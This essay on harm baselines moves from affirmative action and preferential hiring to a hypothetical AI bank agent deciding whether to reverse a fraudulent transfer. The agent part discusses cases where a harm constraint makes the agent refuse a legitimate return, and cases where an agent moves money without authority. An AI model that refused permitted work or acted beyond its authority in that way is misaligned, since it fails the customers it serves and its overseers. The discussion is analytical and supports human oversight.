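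The most direct recent objection is in Lane's *Repairing the Damage* (2025). Lane assumes that systemic racism has harmed ethnic minorities and that universities should therefore diversify their staff, but objects that preferential hiring puts the whole burden on white applicants and none on white professors, who are older. In the United States in 2018, tenure-track professors were 49 years old on average, and new hires were 32. Lane compares the professors to a woman whose son breaks something in a shop, and who pays the shopkeeper with $100 from her sister's purse. Lane grants that the sister owned the $100 while the applicant never owned the job, but says that the applicant has a right to a fair chance of getting it.

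Lane tentatively suggests that some professors should resign so that minority candidates can replace them. The argument depends on the assumption that people share responsibility for what their ethnic group does, in proportion to how long they have belonged to it. That is a lot to accept, since nobody chooses an ethnic group or can easily leave one. There is a simpler case for asking more of existing staff. If an employer's past hiring was biased, the three jobs that the bias provided are among those its staff now hold. A preference does not really undo that wrongful gain, because it leaves those jobs where they are and takes two from later applicants, who would have had five under fair hiring.

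In *Affirmative Action without Competition*, Bengtson calls jobs "competitive" goods because raising one person's chance of getting a job lowers someone else's. Early parole is not competitive, because a prison can release one person sooner without keeping another longer. Jobs in professions that are short of workers, such as nursing in many countries, are also not competitive in practice. Bengtson argues that the charge of reverse discrimination is weaker against preferences in distributing noncompetitive goods.

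An employer can sometimes avoid the competition by adding jobs. Suppose existing staff give up a pay rise to fund two more posts, and both go to the other group. The employer then hires five favoured applicants and seven others, so a favoured applicant still has a 10% chance of being hired. That applicant could object that a fair division of 12 jobs would give him a 12% chance, though the extra jobs would not exist without the preference. The staff bear the cost, as Lane wants, and nobody has to resign.

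Another defence of preferences does not depend on who owes what. In the 1970s, American courts ordered employers from AT&T to the Alabama Highway Patrol to meet temporary numerical hiring targets, because milder orders would have let discrimination continue. If a manager told to hire fairly would still choose eight favoured applicants and two others, an order to take at least five of the others leaves each favoured applicant with the 10% chance he was entitled to. An order to take seven leaves him with less than that. The philosopher Alan Goldman thought that jobs should normally go to the most competent, but he allowed temporary exceptions if they would make opportunities more equal later. That could justify an order to take seven, but only if it does make later opportunities more equal, and the applicants who miss out will not get their chance back.

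The complaint about young applicants is still made. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, argues that because academic hiring is generally zero-sum, preferences for black and female candidates disadvantaged white and male ones. It cites the University of California, Santa Cruz, where two of the 59 assistant professors appointed in the arts, humanities and social sciences between 2020 and 2024 were white men. That number is strikingly small, but how far it falls below a fair share depends on who applied.

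### How American law treats the loss

American employment law comes close to using the entitlement baseline. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion or national origin. A favoured applicant therefore has no claim when his chance falls from 16% to the 10% he would have without discrimination, though he may have one if it then falls to 6%.

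The US Supreme Court once let employers impose the second loss in some cases. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it let a California county promote Diane Joyce to road dispatcher ahead of Paul Johnson, whose interview score was two points higher. Johnson was one of seven qualified candidates, and the Court said he had "no absolute entitlement" to the job. A year earlier, in *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education*, the Court had stopped a school board from laying off white teachers while it kept minority teachers with less seniority. Four justices distinguished layoffs from hiring because they considered losing a job worse than failing to get one. They therefore gave existing staff more protection than applicants, the opposite of what Lane would do.

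In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against racial preferences in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "College admissions are zero-sum", so a benefit for some applicants comes at the expense of others. He also denied that universities could use such preferences to remedy discrimination in society at large. An applicant's baseline is therefore his chance in a competition that ignores race and takes everyone's qualifications as they are, without Rachels's adjustment for unequal schooling. The case concerned universities and did not decide what Title VII allows employers to do.

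*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) was an employment case. The department gave a promotion that Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had sought to a lesbian colleague. It later demoted Ames and gave her old post to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that hers was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. All nine Supreme Court justices held that Title VII does not impose this extra requirement, but they did not decide whether the department had discriminated against her. In the example, the ruling means that someone whose chance falls to 6% under a preference must meet the same standard of proof as someone whose chance is 4% under the bias.

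In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker who challenges a transfer must show some harm to the terms of her employment, but not a significant one. In a 1993 case about city contracts, the Court ruled that businesses could challenge a preference without showing that they would have won a contract, because their injury was being unable to compete on an equal footing. Under Title VII, however, an employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway generally doesn't have to pay damages. Courts can therefore treat the loss of a fair chance as an injury, but they mostly compensate people for losing the job.

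In January 2025, President Donald Trump also revoked President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 executive order, which had required federal contractors to take affirmative action.

### Seeing a loss where there is none

The plan with 12 jobs helps one group without taking anything from the other. Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo (2022), in *If you rise, I fall*, tested whether members of advantaged groups recognize that such policies do not harm them. They ran nine preregistered studies with 4,197 participants.

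In one study, 594 white Americans read about real inequalities, such as white homebuyers receiving about $386.4 billion in mortgage loans while Latino homebuyers received about $12.6 billion. Some participants then read that banks proposed to lend Latino buyers $7.3 billion more without changing the total for white buyers. Others read that the banks would lend Latino buyers $7.3 billion less, or would change nothing. Participants rated how the proposal would affect white buyers' chances of getting a loan, from −3 (greatly harm) to +3 (greatly improve), and the correct answer was always 0.

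In a later study, the researchers assigned all 496 participants to a team called the Rattlers, which had received 126 cash bonuses, compared with 79 for the rival Eagles. Participants voted on a plan that would affect their own chance of a bonus.

| Proposal | Real effect on the participants' group | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| More loans or jobs for the other group | None | −0.50 |
| No change | None | +0.25 |
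| Fewer loans or jobs for the other group | None | +0.47 |
| 50 more bonuses for the Eagles, 5 more for the Rattlers | Better | −1.00 |
| 50 fewer bonuses for the Eagles, 5 fewer for the Rattlers | Worse | +0.71 |

The average white participant thus thought the policy did a little harm, though it did none. The ratings of more and fewer loans or jobs differ by nearly 1 point, or roughly one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary). The gap between the two bonus plans is also about one standard deviation. Only 46% of the Rattlers voted for the plan that made them better off, and 42% voted for the one that made them worse off.

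The result was weaker in some conditions. When a policy closed a gap between two groups of white people, participants rated its effect on the better-off group at −0.13, compared with −0.32 when it closed a gap with another group. That difference was only just statistically significant. When the researchers told participants that everyone who wanted the resource could have it, the rating was −0.12, barely distinguishable from zero.

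Some participants may not have believed what they read. In one version, a policy increased the number of Latino homeowners, and participants rated white buyers' chances of buying a home. They might have expected more buyers to push up prices, whatever the description said. The researchers ran two experiments about team bonuses to exclude such side effects, and the misperception persisted in both. In the second, with 492 participants, a plan that gave the Eagles 50 more bonuses and left the Rattlers' number unchanged got an average rating of −0.36 when participants saw it on its own. In the first experiment, though, the plan with fewer bonuses was to allocate them according to which team had received more the week before. A participant who read quickly could have thought this favored the Rattlers.

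Brown and colleagues also surveyed 821 white and Asian voters about Proposition 16, a 2020 ballot measure to lift California's ban on affirmative action in public employment and universities. On average, these voters expected it to harm their group slightly (a rating of −0.26). Each additional point of perceived harm was associated with nearly double the odds of opposing the measure. The researchers do not call this perception mistaken, because nobody could say for certain how the measure would have affected these voters. The survey can't show that perceived harm caused the opposition, since people who already disliked the measure may have been more inclined to think it would hurt them.

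No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments. Brown's dissertation, *Examining the Causes and Consequences of the Misperception*, investigates the same idea in five studies, but it comes from the same researcher. An earlier study of a related idea reported that reminders of racial progress lead white Americans who think the social order is fair to see more bias against white people. Crawford and his colleagues repeated that study with 1,353 white participants and did not find this effect, according to PsyPost's *Study on racial progress and perceptions of anti-White bias fails to replicate* (2018).

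In three studies by Ballinger, Jiang and Crocker, described by Dolan (2025) in *New research identifies two belief systems that shape reactions to diversity initiatives*, white Americans who thought that diversity programmes help minorities at white people's expense were less likely to support affirmative action. But Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed 20,400 US residents and found that people who see life in general as zero-sum, with gains usually coming at other people's expense, are more likely to support it. These results are compatible because people who see life this way may also think that the favoured group got its advantage at others' expense, as it did in the hiring example.

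In experiments like these, the researchers deliberately chose policies that took nothing away, so the results can show that people sometimes perceive a loss that does not exist, but not that people who lose a real advantage are imagining it. When the employer stops favouring one group, that group's share falls from eight jobs to five. An applicant from that group is right to say that his chances have got worse, but would be wrong to say that they are now worse than fair.

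If he never noticed the advantage, he may well add that. Brown, Phillips and Craig (2026), in *Lay beliefs of privilege*, note that people often avoid recognizing their group's privileges, although recognizing them can increase support for equality. *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*, a review of earlier experiments, found that people see an inequality as larger when they read about one group's disadvantage rather than the other's advantage. But describing the disadvantage can also prompt members of the advantaged group to point to discrimination they have faced themselves. The employer hires the same people whichever description we choose, so perceived harm can change without any change in actual harm.

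### Lost status and lost security

Under equality, a favoured group could also lose something that a question about loans or jobs does not measure, such as its standing in the community. In "Oppression, Harm, and Feminist Philosophy" (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Clair Baleshta argues that standard accounts of harm ignore people's social position, including their race, sex and class. She gives the example of two people who go blind. One has good technology and accessible services, and lives where nobody looks down on blind people. The other has none of this. Baleshta thinks blindness probably harms the second person seriously and may not harm the first at all. She proposes defining harm as an adverse effect on "relational well-being", which takes account of a person's relationships and place in society.

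Social position affects how much a rejection harms an applicant. Suppose five employers are biased in the same way and decide independently. A favoured applicant who tries all five has a 58% chance of at least one offer, while another applicant has an 18% chance. A rejection from one employer harms the second applicant more, because that applicant is less likely to get an offer elsewhere. This difference would be missed if each employer were considered separately.

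Baleshta is mainly concerned with oppressed groups, but her definition could also cover people who lose an unjust status. If well-being depends partly on a person's place in society, a man whose neighbours respected him for a job that only his group could get may be worse off when it opens to everyone. Whether this is a real setback seems to depend on what he valued. If he valued being useful and well regarded, he has lost something good that other people can have too. If he valued ranking above the other group, no fair arrangement could give him what he wants, so his interest is much closer than Tom's to Rawls's example of a person who enjoys other people's lack of liberty. Feinberg would say that any misery he feels does not by itself prove a setback, as with the football fan, but lasting distress can damage a person's health, and health is a welfare interest whatever caused the damage.

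Security is easier to count as a real interest, because people need an income whatever their group used to enjoy. With five employers, ending the bias raises a favoured applicant's chance of getting no offer from 42% to 59%. Someone who took on debt to train for the job, or had a family to support, could suffer badly as a result, even though he had no right to the better odds. But the other applicants' chance of getting no offer falls from 82% to 59%. Under the bias, about 62 of the 100 applicants can expect no offer in the first round, compared with 59 under fair hiring. The employers make 50 offers in both cases, but under the bias more of them go to people who already have one.

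## An AI agent asked to reverse a fraudulent transfer

In the cases so far, people decided whether to undo a gain. A bank could leave that decision to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a payment system. Suppose Tom has tricked Vera into sending him money, and the bank's agent can send it back. The bank has given the agent a no-harm constraint, a rule that forbids harming anyone, or weighs heavily against doing so, even for a good result. A police officer can return a stolen bicycle without a definition of harm, but whoever writes the agent's rule needs one, or must trust the agent to supply its own.

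The figures below come from the bicycle case, divided by 100 to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Tom | Vera | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fraud | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| The agent does nothing | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| The agent returns the money | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

### Comparing an act with a default action

Two formal definitions of harm for AI systems appeared in 2022. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) introduces the first with a medical example. A disease kills half of the patients who get no treatment. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Under either treatment, 80 of every 100 patients survive, but the second kills 10 patients who would have recovered without it, while the first kills none.

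An agent that looks only at survival rates cannot tell these treatments apart. Richens and colleagues therefore begin with the counterfactual account and compare a person's utility (a number for how well off they are) with what it would have been under a "default action":

harm = the expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

Because of the zero, a patient the treatment saves does not cancel out a patient it kills. The benefit of an action is the same expression with the two utilities swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility.

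If the default action is to do nothing, returning the money harms Tom by 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 and benefits Vera by 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08. An absolute no-harm constraint therefore rules out the return, no matter how much Vera would gain.

Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from utility, equal to the harm multiplied by a weight, here called w, rather than proposing an absolute rule. They define this penalty for one person, the agent's "user", so adding up Tom's and Vera's figures goes beyond their paper. Some such step is unavoidable because both are the bank's customers. Counting only Vera as the user would make the return pure benefit, while counting only Tom would make it pure harm.

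Returning the money scores 1.10 − 0.05w and doing nothing scores 1.07, so the agent returns it only if w is below 0.6, which is a mild aversion to harm. An agent with a weight of 1 would need at least 2 units of benefit for each unit of harm, and Vera's gain is only 1.6 times Tom's loss. Richens and colleagues use weights of 10 and 100 to illustrate their method on doses of a psychiatric drug, and an agent with either weight would leave the money with Tom.

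They give no general method for choosing the default action, but one of their examples suggests how we might choose it here. Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. She has no obligation to give him any, so the natural default is that she doesn't, and she has not harmed him. But if Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him. Similarly, if the bank is obliged to return Vera's money, returning it could be the default.

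| | Default: do nothing | Default: return the money |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from returning it | 0.05, to Tom | None |
| Harm from doing nothing | None | 0.08, to Vera |
| An absolute constraint permits | Only doing nothing | Only returning it |
| A penalty favours returning it | If w is below 0.6 | Whatever w is |

The arithmetic is the same in both columns, and whether the reversal harms the holder depends on who ought to have the money. Feinberg included that judgement in his conditions about rights, whereas here a programmer makes it when setting the default.

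Not counting Tom's loss as harm in this way has a drawback. The definition measures harm against the default action, so the default itself can never harm anyone. Beckers and colleagues, who proposed the rival 2022 definition, object that if following clinical guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them does not harm a patient by giving a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking about the harm done by the drug itself should use no treatment as the default. But the bank's agent has to pick one default before it acts. If its default is always to return disputed payments, then by this definition it does no harm when it takes money from an honest shopkeeper whose customer has lied.

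### Comparing the result with a default utility

That rival definition, from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of welfare that the person should not fall below. Under this definition, an act harms someone if it meets two conditions.

1. The person's utility in the actual outcome is below the default.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, causes that outcome rather than a better one.

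Their definition of causation allows some facts to stay fixed while the act varies, so it can handle cases like that of the two fires. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, and the heart attack still causes his death.

Returning the money causes Tom to have 0.50 rather than 0.55, and refusing causes Vera to have 0.52 rather than 0.60. Whether either choice harms someone therefore depends on the first condition. Returning the money harms Tom if his default is 0.55, but not if it is 0.50, because he would then be at his default and not below it. Refusing harms Vera if her default is 0.60.

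| | Vera's default is 0.60 | Vera's default is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's default is 0.55 | Both choices harm someone | Only the return harms |
| Tom's default is 0.50 | Only refusing harms | Neither choice harms |

In the top left cell, an agent under an absolute constraint has no permissible option, because the two defaults add up to 1.15 and no available outcome provides more than 1.10. Keeping an absolute constraint therefore requires compatible defaults. One way to make them compatible is to set each person's default at what that person is entitled to, which gives the bottom left cell.

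Beckers and colleagues do not require this. They say a golfer who keeps his clubs does not harm a friend who was not "entitled to expect" them, but may harm a loyal caddy he has given a set every season. Likewise, failing to tip a waiter may harm him in the United States, where he counts on tips, but not in parts of Europe, where he doesn't. Nobody owes the waiter a tip the way Tom owes Vera her money, so these defaults follow custom and reasonable expectation more than ownership. That could help a fraudster whose scheme lasts long enough for him to rely on it. If Tom has lived on Vera's payments for ten years, he may have come to count on them, as Madoff's customers counted on the balances in their statements. A default based on expectation therefore needs some way to exclude expectations that rest on fraud.

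They regard the freedom to choose a default as an advantage, since it lets people see exactly where they disagree. The bank and Tom can agree on every fact, and on what causes what, and still argue about whether his default is 0.55 or 0.50.

A default utility also handles some cases better than a default action. Suppose Tom has spent part of the money, so returning it overdraws his account and the bank's charges leave his utility at 0.46. He suffers no harm if the default action is returning the money, but he does if the default utility is 0.50, just as he did when he sold his own bicycle and fell below his entitlement baseline.

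But a fixed default can hide a real loss. Suppose that Tom's employer pays him an honest bonus worth 0.04, which raises him to 0.59, and the agent takes the bonus along with Vera's money. He ends up at 0.50, level with his default, so by this measure the agent has not harmed him. Richens and colleagues make a similar objection using the example of a lottery winner who is robbed of half the prize but is still rich. The agent could avoid the mistake by raising Tom's default to 0.54, but only if it knew about the bonus and that he had earned it.

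Beckers and colleagues also define "strict harm", which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, who would have been hurt worse if it had carried on into a stationary car. If his default is to be uninjured, the car harms him but does not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. The passenger replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him, so the verdict also depends on which options the designer put in the model. A bank can affect the verdict in the same way if it gives its agent only two options, to return the money or leave it.

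### Penalties, ceilings and rankings

Other researchers have since used both definitions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems that provably meet a written safety specification, and it uses a default utility to express harm in such a specification. Most later work compares actions instead.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty for causing harm to the training of programs that learn which actions earn the most reward. In their opening example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would in half of the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and leaves patients worse off in only a quarter of the cases. The main penalty depends on how often an action turns out worse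 than a reference action, though the paper also defines a measure of the size of the loss. If the bank used the main penalty, Tom's loss of 0.05 would count as much as the loss of his home.

The bank could also limit the average harm the agent does. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) presents a method for keeping average harm below a limit set by the user, in systems that help human experts choose an answer. Such a system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone goes wrong with its help. If the bank set a limit of 0.01 per request and the agent's other work harmed nobody, the agent could return money in just under a fifth of its requests. Whether Vera got her money back might then depend on how many harmless requests the agent had handled for other customers, such as questions about opening hours.

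Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show in *Counterfactual Harm* that counting how often people do worse can produce a circular ranking. They score tuberculosis treatment outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

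All three average 3.5. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched each time to the treatment less likely to harm would end up with one more likely to harm than no treatment. The circle depends on ignoring how much better or worse each outcome is and changing the baseline at every step. An agent can avoid it by scoring every option by the size of the loss against one fixed default.

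These methods also need a causal model, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person under another action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an outsider who watches an agent can only put bounds on the harm it expects to do. Suppose that 80 per cent of customers do well when an agent leaves disputes alone, and 90 per cent do well when it steps in. Stepping in may harm nobody, or it may harm the 10 per cent who then do badly, if all of them would otherwise have done well. A bank therefore couldn't tell from its agent's record alone exactly how much harm the agent expected to do to people like Tom.

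### The same choice in research on side effects

AI researchers had to choose baselines before anyone wrote these definitions. From about 2017 they worked on agents that do their tasks without needlessly changing anything else, such as a cleaning robot that crosses a room without knocking over a vase. The usual method penalizes the agent for differences between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the baseline is often the state that would result if the agent did nothing.

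*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step, whatever it did earlier.

| Baseline | Tom's position in it | Does returning the money add to the difference? |
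|---|---|---|
| Starting state, agent running before the fraud | 0.50 | No, it removes one |
| Starting state, agent switched on after the fraud | 0.55 | Yes |
| Inaction | 0.55 | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.55 | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in when somebody switched the agent on, which can hardly affect what it should do about the fraud. The usual objection to measuring against the starting state is that it penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. In the first row, this penalty gives the agent a reason to undo Tom's fraud, but it would also give the agent a reason to undo an honest sale or a wedding.

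The inaction baseline can also give the agent a reason to undo what it has done. Suppose it returned the money yesterday. Tom is now at 0.50, and he would be at 0.55 if the agent had never done anything, so it can reduce its penalty by sending the money back to him. The stepwise version removes this incentive because it compares each step only with doing nothing at that step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* prefers it partly because it does not penalize the effects of one action repeatedly, and partly because doing nothing then never incurs a penalty. The second feature is a problem for Vera, because it means the side-effect penalty gives the agent no reason to help her.

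Some of the penalties count any change, harmful or not, while that paper's own penalty counts only changes for the worse. The baseline includes wrongs that other people have committed, which hardly matters for an agent built to clean a room but matters a great deal for one whose task is to correct such a wrong.

### Is Tom's loss on the list?

Developers also use lists of harms to train and test agents. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, classifies unsafe behaviour by where the risk comes from, how the agent goes wrong and what harm results. One of its ten categories of harm, financial and economic harm, covers behaviour that causes "direct or indirect monetary loss" or initiates unauthorized transactions. Returning the money causes Tom a direct monetary loss.

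None of the category definitions mentions who was entitled to the money. The closest term is "unauthorized", but it concerns permission to make a payment, not ownership of the money. An agent could be fully authorized to take money that belongs to Tom, or have no authority to return money that belongs to Vera. A separate fairness category includes the unjust allocation of resources, so leaving the money with Tom could count as a harm there. The list also includes harm from inaction, such as missed opportunities. On a literal reading, both choices may therefore be harmful, as they were with defaults of 0.55 and 0.60.

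The accompanying test consists of 500 records of agents' actions, half of them unsafe. Four AI models from different developers first judged each record, and they disagreed on 227 about whether the agent had behaved safely. People then reviewed those cases in full. The labels therefore depend on judgement as well as on the definitions. A sensible reviewer might well judge an agent safe if it had checked Vera's story and followed the bank's procedure, but the principle about ownership would come from the reviewer rather than the definitions.

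Similarly, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) scores safety and helpfulness separately and counts financial harm as a safety risk. It reports that agents are safer if they can quit a task selectively. An agent that gives up on Vera's request is likely to score as less helpful but no less safe, even though she still doesn't have her money.

### When the agent is wrong about the owner

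Under an exception to the no-harm constraint, returning a wrongful gain would never count as harm. The strongest reason for caution about adding one is that the agent may not know whether there is a wrongful gain to return. Suppose Vera bought a camera from Tom, received it, and now falsely tells the bank that he defrauded her. The welfare figures could be the same as before, 0.55 for Tom and 0.52 for Vera, but this time Tom is entitled to his 0.55. Here is the loss that each choice causes, measured from what people are entitled to.

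| | Tom defrauded Vera | Vera is lying |
|---|---|---|
| The agent returns the money | None | 0.05, to Tom |
| The agent does nothing | 0.08, to Vera | None |

An agent that simply maximized total welfare would pay Vera in both columns, because she gets more out of the money and paying her raises the total from 1.07 to 1.10 either way. The inaction baseline protects an honest Tom from this, but it protects a dishonest Tom equally well because it doesn't take into account who owns what.

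If the agent instead tries to minimize the expected loss in the table, it should pay Vera whenever the probability that she is telling the truth is above 0.05/0.13, or about 38 per cent. It would then sometimes take money from a man who was probably honest. A civil court would normally require her to show that her account was more likely true than not, which gives some protection to whoever has the money now. A practical reason for this standard is that many more people would report their purchases as frauds if a 38 per cent chance were enough.

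People could also exploit an exception for wrongful gains by describing a seizure as restitution. Tom could report the transfer first and say that Vera had defrauded him. Governments have done this too, as when Charles X presented his demand on Haiti as compensation. An agent with no exception in its rule would refuse to carry out such a demand, since it would leave the Haitians worse off than inaction would. If the rule exempted restitution, the agent would have to decide whether the demand qualified, and a persuasive lawyer might convince it that it did.

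An agent can also make errors that have nothing to do with ownership. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that Li (2026) tested agents in situations where the first attempt to change a record was still pending, or where the same request had arrived twice. The agents repeated the change in 56 to 74 per cent of cases. If the bank's agent did this, Tom would pay Vera twice. Assuming the second payment costs him as much as the first, he would fall to 0.45, losing 0.05 of his own as well as the 0.05 that was Vera's. Giving each request a unique key, so that the payment system ignores duplicates, makes this error much rarer.

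### Who may send it back?

Even if the agent is certain, and correct, that Tom defrauded Vera, that alone does not entitle it to return the money. A hacker who broke into the bank and reversed the transfer would also leave Tom at 0.50 and Vera at 0.60, and on either definition the harm to Tom would be the same. As with the bicycle, Tom's duty to repay Vera does not determine who may make him repay her. The agent needs authority, which might come from the law, the bank's contract with Tom or an instruction from someone entitled to give it.

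An authorized act can still be harmful. A bank might have a contractual right to charge Tom so much for the reversal that he can't pay his rent, but the charge would still leave him below any plausible default. An act can also be harmless but unauthorized. A no-harm constraint is therefore a poor substitute for a rule about authority. It stops the agent from returning stolen money that it is authorized to return, and adding a generous exception lets it return money that it has no authority to move.

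The agent could instead put a hold on the money and refer the case to an authorized employee. Suppose the delay causes a loss of 0.01 to the rightful owner, whoever that is, and the employee always finds the right answer. Let p be the probability that Tom defrauded Vera, and suppose the agent minimizes expected loss, as before. Referring the case is better than paying Vera at once if 0.05 × (1 − p) is more than 0.01, which is true when p is below 80 per cent. It is better than doing nothing if 0.08p is more than 0.01, which is true when p is above 12.5 per cent. The agent should therefore refer the case when p is between 12.5 and 80 per cent. Above 80 per cent, paying Vera at once has the lower expected loss, but the bank may reasonably insist on a referral anyway. If the agent could settle any case it was confident about, its authority would grow with its confidence, and a badly calibrated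 agent would have the most authority when it was most mistaken.

An absolute no-harm constraint may forbid even the referral. The hold makes Tom slightly worse off than inaction would, and if the employee is going to return the money, reporting the fraud leads to Tom's whole loss of 0.05. A method from Richens and colleagues helps here. In their example, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, and they measure what Alice did to Bob by leaving out the effect of her act on Eve's behaviour. One could likewise leave out whatever reaches Tom through the employee's decision, so that the report does him no harm. Beckers and colleagues complain that nobody has given a principled way to choose which paths to leave out. There is a fair reason to leave out this one, since the employee hears from Tom and decides independently, but that reason no longer applies if the employee approves whatever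 the agent sends.

Another possible baseline is referral to a human. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Kosoy (2021) measures an agent's performance against that of an agent that always delegates to a human. Adapted to harm, this would compare the return with what an authorized employee would have done. If the employee would have paid Vera, the agent harms nobody by paying her. This baseline is only as good as the employee's decisions, but it does not treat the fraudster's balance as the default.

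A bank employee can act within hours, but the bank may have its own interest in the outcome, for instance if it must refund Vera whenever it fails to recover the money. A court is more independent, must hear both sides and give reasons, and allows an appeal, but it may take months and cost more than the sum in dispute. Until one of them decides, the hold matters most, because Tom can send the money abroad in minutes, and after that no ruling will bring it back. So there is a good case for giving an agent authority to freeze payments before giving it authority to reverse them.

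In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) designs a system along these lines for insuring agents. It covers actions with outside effects, such as payments, refunds and emails. Each action has a "safe default" that serves the same intention with the least commitment to the outside world. For example, the safe default for paying an invoice is to draft the payment for someone to approve. The system charges the agent for the extra risk of acting instead of taking the safe default, and deducts the charge from a budget. When the budget cannot cover an action, the system blocks it, replaces it with the safe default or passes it to a human.

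Two features of the design bear on Tom's case. The contract fixes the safe defaults in advance, so an operator can't look at the charge and then pick a more convenient comparison. Within one account and period, the charges depend only on the total exposure at the start and the end, so the agent gains nothing by splitting a refund. If the charge for a total of x thousand dollars is x², for example, a single refund of $3,000 adds a charge of 9, and three refunds of $1,000 add 1, 3 and 5, which also total 9. But Chen prices expected losses under a contract, which may not be Tom's or Vera's losses, so the size of the charge doesn't show whether a return is right.

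AI developers' rules lean the same way on authority. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used to train them, keeps absolute prohibitions for a few very high-stakes cases and otherwise has Claude weigh harms against benefits. It gives Claude a special responsibility for harm it causes itself, and puts many limits on stepping in to prevent harm nobody has asked it to address. An agent whose job is to review disputed transfers would therefore be in a different position from one that came across Tom's fraud while preparing his tax return. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, as THE Journal reported in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules. If the bank requires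 a second signature and nobody is there to give it, an agent under that code would have to make Vera wait until someone could sign.

No published test appears to show how current models handle a case like Tom's. Researchers could give an agent the same transfer and balances many times, change only the evidence about who owned the money and whether the agent had permission to move it, and record when it paid, refused or asked. An agent that refused in every version would be following the inaction baseline, regardless of what its developer had written.
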